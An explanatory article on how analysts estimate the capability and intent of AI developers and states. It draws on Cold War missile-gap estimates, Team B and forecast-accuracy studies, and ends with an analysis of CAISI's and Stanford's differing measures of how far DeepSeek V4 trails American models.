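# How analysts compare AI developers and states as strategic actors

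## What analysts ask about a strategic actor

A strategic actor is an organisation that pursues goals while anticipating what its rivals will do. States are the usual example, but analysts now also apply the term to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whose artificial intelligence (AI) models are among the most capable of the day. Analysts ask what such an actor can do, what it wants, and whether it can organise itself to achieve what it wants. Much of their method comes from the Cold War, when American analysts had to estimate Soviet forces and aims from outside and sometimes got them badly wrong.

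Capability is what an actor could do with its models, chips, money and people. In AI, a large part of capability is compute, the processing power available to train and run models. Intent is what the actor aims to do with that capability, which may differ from what it says. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that several American developers say openly that they are trying to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Such a system is commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions vary, so an analyst who claims that someone is "racing to AGI" has to say which one applies before anybody can check the claim.

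### Singer's formula

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer put the first two questions into a single line:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Defence analysts still use a shortened version, "threat equals capability times intent", which Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces to Singer's article. The short version leaves out that capability and intent are estimates and that the threat is a perception. The formula therefore describes what an observer believes about a rival, and the observer may misjudge the rival's capability, its intent, or both.

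Suppose an analyst scores capability and intent from 0 to 1 and multiplies them to estimate threat. A well-armed ally might score 0.9 for capability and 0.05 for intent, while a militant group with hardly any weapons might score 0.05 and 0.9. Both threats come to 0.045. If either score is zero, the threat is zero. The ally's threat could rise much faster than the militant group's, because a change of government could raise its intent from 0.05 to 0.5 and make the threat ten times larger without any new weapons. The militant group would have to build or buy weapons to match that increase, which usually takes time and leaves traces. Small errors also matter more when a score is low. An analyst who cannot tell an intent of 0.05 from one of 0.10 could misjudge the threat by a factor of two.

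Singer, writing about disarmament, proposed reducing capability by having states hand their weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough writes that the Cold War threat instead fell to zero through a change in intent, when the Soviet Union collapsed and its hostility ended. Zero overstates the drop, since the arsenal survived and hostile intent can return. Intent also has no unit of measurement, so the formula is more useful as a reminder of what to ask than as a calculation.

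The multiplication also treats capability and intent as separate, but observers often infer a rival's intent from the capabilities it chooses to build. AI makes that inference harder. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), of OpenAI, argued that foundation models, large models that serve many purposes, lower the cost of turning a civilian system to military use. An outsider can learn much less about an owner's plans from a general-purpose language model than from a warship.

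Singer's formula has no term for organisation, and this omission distorts estimates of both capability and intent. *Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006) gives the example of Soviet weapons. Design bureaus with political clout or prestigious teams consistently took a disproportionate share of Soviet defence capital, so the arsenal partly reflected internal politics. Western analysts who read it as an optimised plan against the United States inferred an intent that did not exist. Organisational strength here means an actor's ability to turn resources into coordinated action, which includes the ability to recruit, make decisions, keep secrets, adopt technology (including technology developed elsewhere) and control its own systems.

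Analysts need to assess an actor's organisation separately before including it in a score, because poor organisation reduces the danger from deliberate action but adds to the danger of accidents. If organisation were a third factor, a capable, hostile and chaotic actor would score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.081, a tenth of what Singer's two terms give. That lower score is reasonable for deliberate action, but it misses the harm that an actor may do unintentionally when it cannot control its own systems.

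### Net assessment

These questions concern one actor at a time, while net assessment compares rivals, weighing their strengths, weaknesses and interactions together over years. Bracken explains that "net" means what it does in "net profit". An accountant subtracts costs from revenue, and a net assessor sets the plans and habits of the opponent ("Red") against those of the assessor's own side ("Blue"). Intelligence services concentrate on the adversary, but net assessment also needs an equally tough evaluation of one's own side, as the U.S. Space Force stresses.

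The Pentagon has an office for this practice, the Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall led from its founding in 1973 until he retired in 2015, according to *Measures of Power* (Center for a New American Security, 2019). Press headlines collected in the encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment* report that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, moved to disestablish the office in March 2025 and restored it in downgraded form that October.

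A ranking compares competitors on one scale at one date, while a net assessor wants to know how they will respond to each other. If country A leads country B in chips, a net assessor asks how B will respond, perhaps by training models that need less compute or by building its own chips, and what A will do then. Net assessors also look at long time spans. Bracken points out that China's military capacity changes little from one year to the next, yet the number of Chinese missiles facing Taiwan grew from almost none to more than 800 in the twenty years before he wrote.

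Net assessors also look for asymmetries, the ways in which competitors compete differently. In the 1970s, General Motors watched Ford and Chrysler, which bought the same steel and hired from the same labour markets, but overlooked Toyota and Nissan, which ran production and inventory on different principles. Scoring all five firms on the measures Detroit cared about would not have revealed that difference.

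Net assessment uses loose methods such as scenarios, war games, trend analysis and judgement. Bracken defends them by arguing that optimisation methods need a well-structured problem, and most strategic problems lack much structure. But a net assessment is hard to reproduce, and two competent teams may reach different answers. Anyone can recompute a ranking, though it may measure something analysts don't need to know.

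### Developers and states

A state makes law, commands armed force, raises taxes and controls a territory, including any data centres and power stations there. A developer has models, researchers who know how to build the next one, revenue, and the power to grant or refuse access. That last power depends on how the developer releases its models. It can cut off a customer who uses a model running on its own computers, but it cannot take back an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

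AI developers have more money for AI and more technical expertise than most governments. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal compares more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025. The comparison slightly overstates the firms' lead because it excludes Pentagon spending and compares all private investment with public research spending alone, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Segal adds that the companies could deny weaker states data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. CNAS (2025) found that technical knowledge of advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the US government is trying to catch up.

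A developer still differs from a state because it depends on some government for its legal existence, its permits and often its contracts. Governments can use that dependence, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic in 2026. The relationship also varies by country. Segal judges that the Communist Party is in command in China, though the interests of party and firms do not always overlap. He sees no settled balance in the United States.

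An assessor therefore has to decide whose capability and whose intent a piece of evidence concerns, the developer's or the state's. Patell and Guest give three reasons why this is hard. A government can buy what its companies build. In 2025, for example, the Pentagon made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Governments and developers may also grow closer in future. Finally, even where a government and a developer have few ties, a foreign rival may believe they are closely linked.

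There is evidence for that last possibility. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, Xiao studied the aftermath using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which uses a weighted mix of comparison cases to estimate what would have happened without the event. Military publications on AI rose significantly after AlphaGo's win. Xiao's reading of the texts suggests that this was because Chinese military researchers took DeepMind's results as a signal of American state power.

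DeepMind is a London laboratory owned by the American company Alphabet, and a board game is quite different from a weapon. Xiao's counts measure attention, so they cannot show whether the Chinese researchers were right about the connection. That hardly matters for Singer's purposes, because a company's result had still become part of one state's estimate of another.

### Four kinds of indicator and four tests

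Analysts can't observe capability, intent or organisation directly, so they infer them from four kinds of indicator. Inputs are the resources an actor uses, such as chips, money and staff. Outputs are the results, such as models, test scores and sales. Statements include strategy papers, speeches and safety policies. Behaviour is what the actor does when it has to choose, such as whom it hires, what it releases or withholds, and which promises it drops when they become hard to keep.

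Whether analysts measure inputs or outputs can change the answer. The United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, according to Segal, a lead of five to one in an input (GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models). In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models and China produced fifteen, a lead of less than three to one in an output. Both figures can be right, because Chinese developers may get more from each chip, or a count of "notable" models may hide differences in quality. Analysts can't tell from these figures which explanation is correct.

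Whether an indicator deserves trust depends on four tests. One is validity, or whether it measures the right thing. A count of chips on American soil shows where the chips are, but an analyst who wants to know who can use them has to find out who rents them. Another is reliability, or whether independent assessors agree when given the same evidence. *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) applies both tests to the scale that American intelligence agencies use to grade their own reports.

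The other two tests are whether the subject can manipulate the indicator and whether the indicator is current. A developer that knows the questions in a test can train its model on them, and a state can parade missiles that do not work. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a common directive for American intelligence analysts from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), tells them to describe the weaknesses of their sources, including possible deception, the source's motives and bias, and the age of the information.

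An indicator can be reliable and still be wrong. In 1941 the journalist John Gunther wrote that Britain was, as everyone knew, the strongest military power in Asia. Bracken recounts that Gunther had interviewed leaders in six countries that summer. Their agreement would have passed a check for reliability, but they were describing a balance of power that no longer existed, as Japan showed within months.

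### Costly signals

Statements are the easiest indicator to manipulate, since peaceful and aggressive actors can both say they are peaceful. International relations scholars call such statements "cheap talk". A costly signal is an act that an actor with other intentions would lose too much by imitating. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorts these signals by whether the actor takes the loss now or later, and by whether the loss depends on what the actor does next. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four resulting types to AI.

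| Type | When the actor pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example in AI, from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building large facilities for testing models |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: keeping the commitment recovers some of it | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Keeping account of how data centres use AI chips |
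| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only a broken promise costs anything | Publicly committing to test and evaluate models |

CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because a sunk cost can't be recovered whatever the sender does next. Quek's account, in which the cost of a signal separates sincere senders from bluffers, covers both of these as well as installment and reducible costs. In his experiments, reducible costs made a threat more credible even when they were low, while the other three did so only when they were high.

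Even a costly signal may fail to distinguish sincere actors from bluffers when the stakes are large enough. Patell and Guest consider a country about to gain overwhelming power from AI, whose rival is considering a preventive war. Let *c* be the country's loss from the war and *V* be an aggressive government's gain from using its new power. A restrained government would give up to *c* for a signal that prevents the war. An aggressive government would give up to *c* + *V*, because it would avoid the war and then gain from conquest. If *c* is 5 and *V* is 20, the limits are 5 and 25. The aggressive government would therefore match any sunk cost the restrained one is willing to bear.

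Intentions may also change after the signal. In the same model, the rival stays peaceful only if the probability that a restrained government later turns aggressive is no greater than *c* divided by the rival's loss from domination. If the rival would lose 5 from war (*c*) and 100 from domination, it fights when that probability exceeds 5 per cent. The restrained government is in the position of the well-armed ally in Singer's formula. Patell and Guest present this as the hardest case, and think reassurance is more feasible when the rival is unsure that the power to dominate is possible or that the country is on course to get it.

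### Probability and confidence

Even with good indicators, an analyst is left with uncertainty about both the probability of an event and the qualityof the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate, which determines the analyst's confidence in it. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about five hundred heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 50 per cent, with high confidence. Someone who has never seen the coin and suspects a trick may also say 50 per cent, but with low confidence, and ten tosses could change their mind.

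ODNI requires analysts to express likelihood in one of seven bands. "Almost no chance" means 1 to 5 per cent, "likely" means 55 to 80, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99. It also forbids them to state likelihood and confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst might write that a Chinese developer will likely match today's best American model within a year, then add in a separate sentence that confidence is low because most of the evidence is the developer's own test scores.

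Analysts have not always followed the rule closely. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* criticizes a US intelligence estimate on Iran in which analysts judged "with high confidence" that the country would be unable to produce and reprocess enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. The judgement gives no likelihood, so readers cannot tell whether the analysts meant 80 per cent or 99. According to the National Intelligence University, the directive also did not define the confidence levels it asked analysts to state, and agencies drew up their own inconsistent criteria. Two agencies that report "high confidence" may therefore be making claims of different strength.

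## How the missile gap and Soviet intentions were estimated

American intelligence agencies jointly estimated the number of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in papers called National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). Until September 1961 their figures were far too high, and the "missile gap" was the Soviet lead that these figures implied. Historians can check the estimates because they are now public and later analysis established how many launchers the Soviet Union had.

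### The missile estimates

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and it launched the first two artificial satellites soon afterwards. That December, the CIA briefing *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957) moved the estimated date of the first Soviet capability from 1960–61 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. A first capability meant up to ten prototype missiles, with trained crews and finished launching sites.

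American analysts had little evidence to work with. The Soviet military showed its weapons mainly at parades and air displays, where it controlled what foreigners saw. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten heavy bombers seem to have flown past more than once, in different formations, at a display in 1955. Observers concluded that at least 20 were flying and that, allowing for aircraft under repair, up to 40 existed. American estimates of bomber production stayed too high through the end of 1957.

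The agencies had no evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union was building, so they estimated how many it could build. In the CIA memorandum *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959), analysts explained that they knew nothing of Soviet intentions and had arbitrarily chosen forces of 100 and 500 missiles as yardsticks. They judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles about three years after its first deployment, probably in 1962. They may well have been right about capacity, but nobody knew whether Moscow had ordered 500 missiles. The defence secretary, Neil McElroy, nevertheless testified in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

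The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the impression of a missile gap by claiming in February 1959 that mass production of missiles had begun. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, recounts that CIA analysts accepted this as fact. The testing record was evidence against it. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more test launches by July 1959, but when it met in August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and that the Soviets were not rushing.

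The agencies then tried to forecast what the Soviet Union would do, in an NIE of February 1960 that the State Department has published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. They first calculated that a Soviet planner would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. Only a crash programme could deliver that many, and the agencies saw no sign of one, so they estimated 140 to 200. Parkinson and Potter add that the low end of this range matched the output of one factory and the high end the output of two, so capacity still shaped the numbers that the agencies were now presenting as a forecast.

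The Air Force dissented over Soviet intent. Its intelligence chief thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" rather than just deterrence, and projected that they would have 640 launchers by mid-1963.

| Launchers at | NIE, February 1960 | Air Force dissent, February 1960 | NIE, June 1961 | NIE, September 1961 | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
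| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (for September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The February 1960 forecast of Soviet missile numbers was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 and four to five times too high for mid-1963. The ratio shrank because the Soviets eventually built missiles in quantity. The absolute error kept growing, so the smaller ratio does not show that the agencies were better at forecasting further ahead. Even their figure for mid-1960, only months away, was almost nine times too high, because they did not know how many missiles the Soviets already had.

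### What the photographs changed

During 1960 the agencies searched for the missiles, and one working group evaluated about 95 suspected launch locations but could confirm only the test range. Analysts also estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. The Air Force replied that American intelligence collection was missing the evidence. U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so neither side could settle the matter.

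Missing evidence made the disagreement worse. In the August 1960 NIE, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of the missile production rate and could not identify a single operational site. They still offered three possible Soviet programmes, with 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The director of central intelligence chose 400, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The Army objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to overestimates.

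The Army was right about the evidence, and its figures came closest. But Parkinson and Potter note that the 36 dissenting footnotes in this NIE served the short-term interests of the individual services, so the Army's low number doesn't prove its method was better. An analyst reading the document in 1960 would have had to judge the argument separately from the agency that made it.

Two new sources resolved the dispute. Corona satellites returned their first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, three months after the Soviets shot down a U-2, which ended U-2 flights over the country. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to create the impression of a huge programme that hardly existed. Penkovskiy's word alone could not settle the question,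 but it gave analysts a reason to take seriously the photographs that showed no missiles.

By September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. In that month's NIE, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, they reported that satellite photographs had ruled out missile complexes in many suspected areas, and they cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers. The upper figure allowed for sites the satellites might have missed.

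The agencies also worked out why they had been wrong. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was large and used fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long. The agencies now believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. American analysts had seen continued SS-6 tests and inferred large-scale deployment, although the rocket was also the main launcher for the Soviet space programme. The agencies' new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 included the true figure of 91, while the Air Force still expected about 250.

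The earlier estimates were partly right. The photographs confirmed the June estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. The Soviet Union had a large missile force, but very little of it could hit the United States.

Long-range forecasting remained difficult even with better photographs, because satellites could show silos under construction but not whether Soviet leaders had decided to build hundreds more. According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the agencies tended to underestimate future Soviet forces during the 1960s because they failed to recognise what Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles.

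### How leaders and intelligence services judge intent

In the February 1960 estimate, the agencies used their beliefs about Soviet aims to estimate a missile force they could not see. Once they could count the weapons, they could infer the aims from the force instead. In *Knowing the Adversary*, Yarhi-Milo studied how leaders and intelligence organisations judge an adversary's long-term intentions. Her three cases are British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, American assessments of the Soviet Union under President Carter, and American assessments under President Reagan as the Cold War was ending.

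She tested three explanations against the historical record. The "behaviour thesis" holds that observers infer an adversary's intentions from its actions, especially those that require sacrifices. The "capabilities thesis" holds that they infer intentions from its military power. Her own "selective attention thesis" holds that different observers notice different evidence. Each thesis predicts a different pattern in the archives. If the capabilities thesis were right, for example, the growth of Soviet forces should have made both a president and his intelligence agencies more alarmed.

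According to its abstract, her related article, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, examined 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Yarhi-Milo found strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two. Leaders gave most weight to vivid information that was personal and emotionally involving, such as their impressions of a foreign leader they had met. Intelligence organisations gave priority to the adversary's military inventory. They had become experts on weapons through years of collecting data on them, and they used that expertise to predict intentions.

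In an interview with Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, she said that a leader's intuition sometimes has more effect than intelligence reports. This can be reasonable, because a meeting may reveal something that a count of tanks cannot, particularly when a new leader has inherited an arsenal from a predecessor with other aims. But the adversary knows the meeting matters and can put on a show, much as the Soviet air force did at its 1955 display. Weapons are harder to fake once satellites can see them, though they may reflect what a state's planners wanted many years earlier.

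Her evidence explains how people judge intent, not whether they judge it correctly. It comes from three cases, all involving great powers and two involving the same pair, so it is unclear how widely the pattern holds. Still, readers of any such judgement can use the finding to check what evidence it rests on. A president and an intelligence agency who agree about an adversary may have relied on separate evidence, which would make their agreement more convincing. If they disagree, each may have overlooked the evidence that persuaded the other.

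### Team B

In 1976 George Bush, then director of central intelligence, let outside experts challenge the official view of the Soviet Union. His predecessor, William Colby, had refused a similar request because he doubted that an ad hoc group could produce a more thorough assessment. The official analysts became "Team A" and the outside experts "Team B". Team B worked from the intelligence data behind the official estimates and wrote its own report. The historian Richard Pipes led its panel on Soviet aims.

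Pipes's panel concluded that Soviet leaders were more offensively than defensively minded. In passages quoted by Power Line, a partisan blog, it wrote that Moscow was preparing for a third world war "as if it were unavoidable". It added that Soviet leaders might well expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to pursue dominance much more aggressively. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, notes that the report also highlighted the view that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike.

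The encyclopedia entry *Team B* quotes Raymond Garthoff, a scholar who reviewed the declassified record, as writing that virtually all of Team B's criticisms "proved to be wrong". It also cites a critic who faulted the panel for describing the Soviet economy as large and expanding and for predicting a rapid military build-up on that basis. Podvig argues that even a theoretical ability to attack American ICBMs probably could not have brought Moscow any tangible political gain, because the outcome was so uncertain and the rest of the American nuclear force so strong.

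Team B's claim about Soviet expectations is harder to check. Soviet leaders could have expected in 1976 to achieve superiority and then failed, so the failure alone does not refute the claim. For the same reason, a large Soviet arsenal would not have proved it. Testing it would require records of what Soviet leaders believed at the time.

Defenders of Team B put more weight on its criticism of method. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that an adversary reasons as one's own side does, and with showing that analysts looked at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. Critics of the CIA had a genuine grievance over the underestimates of the 1960s. Official analysts also shared some of Team B's views. An intelligence paper reproduced in Nonpro Archive's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (2023) lists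 among its points of agreement that the Soviet Union did not seek a long-term equilibrium and had not accepted mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each side is safe when both can destroy the other.

That reply supports some of Team B's premises but not its conclusions. A government can reject equilibrium without planning a first strike, and it can want superiority without being able to afford it. Team B's members had replaced one set of shared assumptions with another, which made them less likely to raise such distinctions. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the Senate Intelligence Committee accepted that outside review was legitimate and that some criticisms were valid, especially on technical questions. It also found that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one segment of opinion and spent much of its effort attacking old NIEs when it was supposed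 to produce alternatives to the current one.

### Scoring many forecasts

Famous failures cannot show how accurate intelligence analysts usually are. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who estimates a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged badly or had bad luck. The usual solution is to collect many forecasts and check whether generals win about 70 per cent of the battles they give a 70 per cent chance of winning.

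In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared the probabilities attached to 1,514 forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from about six years of intelligence reports by a Canadian government unit. In *Policy Options*, Mandel gives the example of a forecast that two countries were "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, to decide to launch an offensive war in the coming six months.

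They measured two kinds of accuracy. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Discrimination is the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't. If half the events happen, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events will happen.

Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 80 per cent to each of 50 events, of which 48 happen, and 20 per cent to each of another 50, of which 2 happen. A common measure of calibration error, for which zero is perfect, squares the difference between the stated and actual rates. This gives (0.80 − 0.96)² = 0.0256 for the first group and the same for the second. A similar measure of discrimination squares the difference between each group's actual rate and the overall rate of 50 per cent. This gives (0.96 − 0.50)² = 0.2116, again the same for both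 groups, out of a possible 0.25. The analyst is very good at separating events that happen from those that don't, but should have given probabilities closer to 0 and 100 per cent.

The Canadian analysts resembled the analyst in the example above. They scored highly on both measures, and their calibration errors came mostly from underconfidence. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and underconfidence was greater on harder forecasts. Mandel and Barnes showed that an organisation could reduce the error by replacing the analysts' probabilities with more extreme ones. In the example, an editor who knew the analyst's record would change 80 per cent to 96 and 20 to 4.

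Easy questions could also produce good results, since a forecaster can score well by predicting that most things will stay as they are. The follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 expressed probability in words that the researchers could convert into numbers. It found no support for easy topics as the explanation for the skill. Forecasts in the reports' authoritative key judgements, for instance, did as well as the rest.

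This record is good evidence about forecasts with a clear outcome, such as whether a war starts within six months. It may be weak evidence about judgements like Team B's, because a study of this kind has to leave out questions whose answers nobody can establish, often including those about long-term intent. Analysts who forecast over months also find out fairly soon when they are wrong, while those who judged Soviet aims in 1976 waited years and still disagree about the answer.

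Long-range judgements also give researchers fewer independent cases. The February 1960 NIE contains forecasts for four successive years, but all four assumed that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 widely. That assumption was wrong, which made all four forecasts wrong, so they are closer to one mistake than four. The same problem would arise in estimating a rival's AI capability, where figures for several years may all depend on one untested assumption about how much of its capacity the rival will use.

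## How far DeepSeek V4 trailed American models

American analysts can download and test many of the best Chinese AI models, whereas their predecessors in 1960 had no Soviet missile to examine. On 24 April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model. A week later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation that put V4 about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). That same spring, however, Stanford University's annual AI Index described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed".

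DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The eight-month lag is backward-looking and measures how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. The forward-looking lag, or how long DeepSeek will need to match the American models of April 2026, could be longer or shorter.

### The nine tests

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks, which are standard problem sets with a fixed scoring method. They covered five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out benchmarks, whose questions stay private so that developers cannot train on them. One was CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. The other was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation calls this set "semi-private" because a few outside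 parties may have seen it.

CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance and did not select tests based on results. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are OpenAI models, and Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
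| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests and beat Opus 4.6 on each. The tests use high-school competition problems, and every model in the table solved at least 90 per cent of them, so they may be too easy to show which model is best. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test, a collection of hard hacking challenges. V4's cyber score is less certain than the others because CAISI ran it on only some of the challenges and estimated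 its results on the rest.

### From test scores to a single number

CAISI could have averaged the nine percentages, but an average treats a point gained on an easy test like a point gained on a hard one. It used a method based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. The AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. CAISI used the simplest version, which has one parameter per task:

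p = σ(θ − δ)

Here *p* is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated θ and δ by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. It fitted 35 models on 16 benchmarks. V4 was tested on fewer, but the method can place models on the same scale even if they weren't all given the same tests.

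CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. This stopped the three mathematics tests from dominating the result, but ARC-AGI-2, V4's only test of abstract reasoning, counted as much as all three combined.

CAISI rates capability on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of solving it are about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93 per cent.

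The gap looks smaller on very easy or very hard tasks. The formula gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of about 99 per cent on tasks where V4 succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and about 12 per cent on tasks where V4 succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Two models 460 points apart can therefore get almost the same marks in mathematics.

The formula also assumes that each model has one general capability, and V4's results fit that assumption poorly. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests but scored 199 points lower overall. CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it was simple and predicted results well. The table is still more useful than the overall score to someone choosing a model for mathematics.

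### Why DeepSeek's tests gave a different answer

CAISI gave V4's score a margin of error of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 and V4 were exactly level, the American frontier had gained 460 points in about eight and a half months, or 54 a month. At that rate, 28 points is only about two weeks of progress.

The choice of tests matters much more. DeepSeek's own technical report presented V4 as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI reproduced the company's result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly, and it did not accuse DeepSeek of inventing its scores. V4 fell behind on tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report, including PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges.

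V4 solved 74 per cent of SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but only 44 per cent of PortBench, which is private. One explanation for this 30-point drop is that DeepSeek's training data contained public test questions. GPT-5.5 dropped by only 3 points, but GPT-5.4 mini, an American model with a similar overall score to V4's, dropped by 32. PortBench may therefore just be harder, so that weaker models from either country do badly on it. These scores aren't enough to determine whether DeepSeek trained on the public test.

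The match with GPT-5 also depends on which tests CAISI used. Four of V4's nine tests appear in a table that CAISI published in December 2025, which includes GPT-5. V4 scored higher than GPT-5 on all four, by 11 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 3 to 5 points on the others. This comparison is rough because CAISI may have changed its procedure between the two evaluations. But for the two models to match overall, GPT-5 must have scored higher on other tests, and an analyst who gave those tests less weight would report a shorter lag.

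### What Stanford's 2.7 per cent means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compared American and Chinese models using ratings from Arena, a public platform that rates models from users' votes on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI divided the 39-point difference by the Chinese model's score and reported an American lead of 2.7 per cent.

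The ratings work like chess ratings, so the difference can be converted into an expected share of votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

In other words, voters would prefer Claude's answer about 56 times out of 100. That lead is small, but expressing it as 2.7 per cent is meaningless because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the scores would be 503 and 464, and the lead would become 8.4 per cent without any vote changing. The same calculation on CAISI's scale would give GPT-5.5 an equally meaningless lead of 58 per cent over V4. The press nevertheless repeated the conclusion of near-parity, as in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

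Stanford HAI and CAISI could both be right, since they measured different things. Arena's users ask whatever they like, and two good models may both answer an ordinary request well, whereas CAISI chose tasks that many models fail. Stanford HAI and CAISI also compared different models at different times. GPT-5.5 came out after Stanford HAI had collected its data, and on CAISI's scale it was 261 points ahead of Opus 4.6, the model that had led Arena in March.

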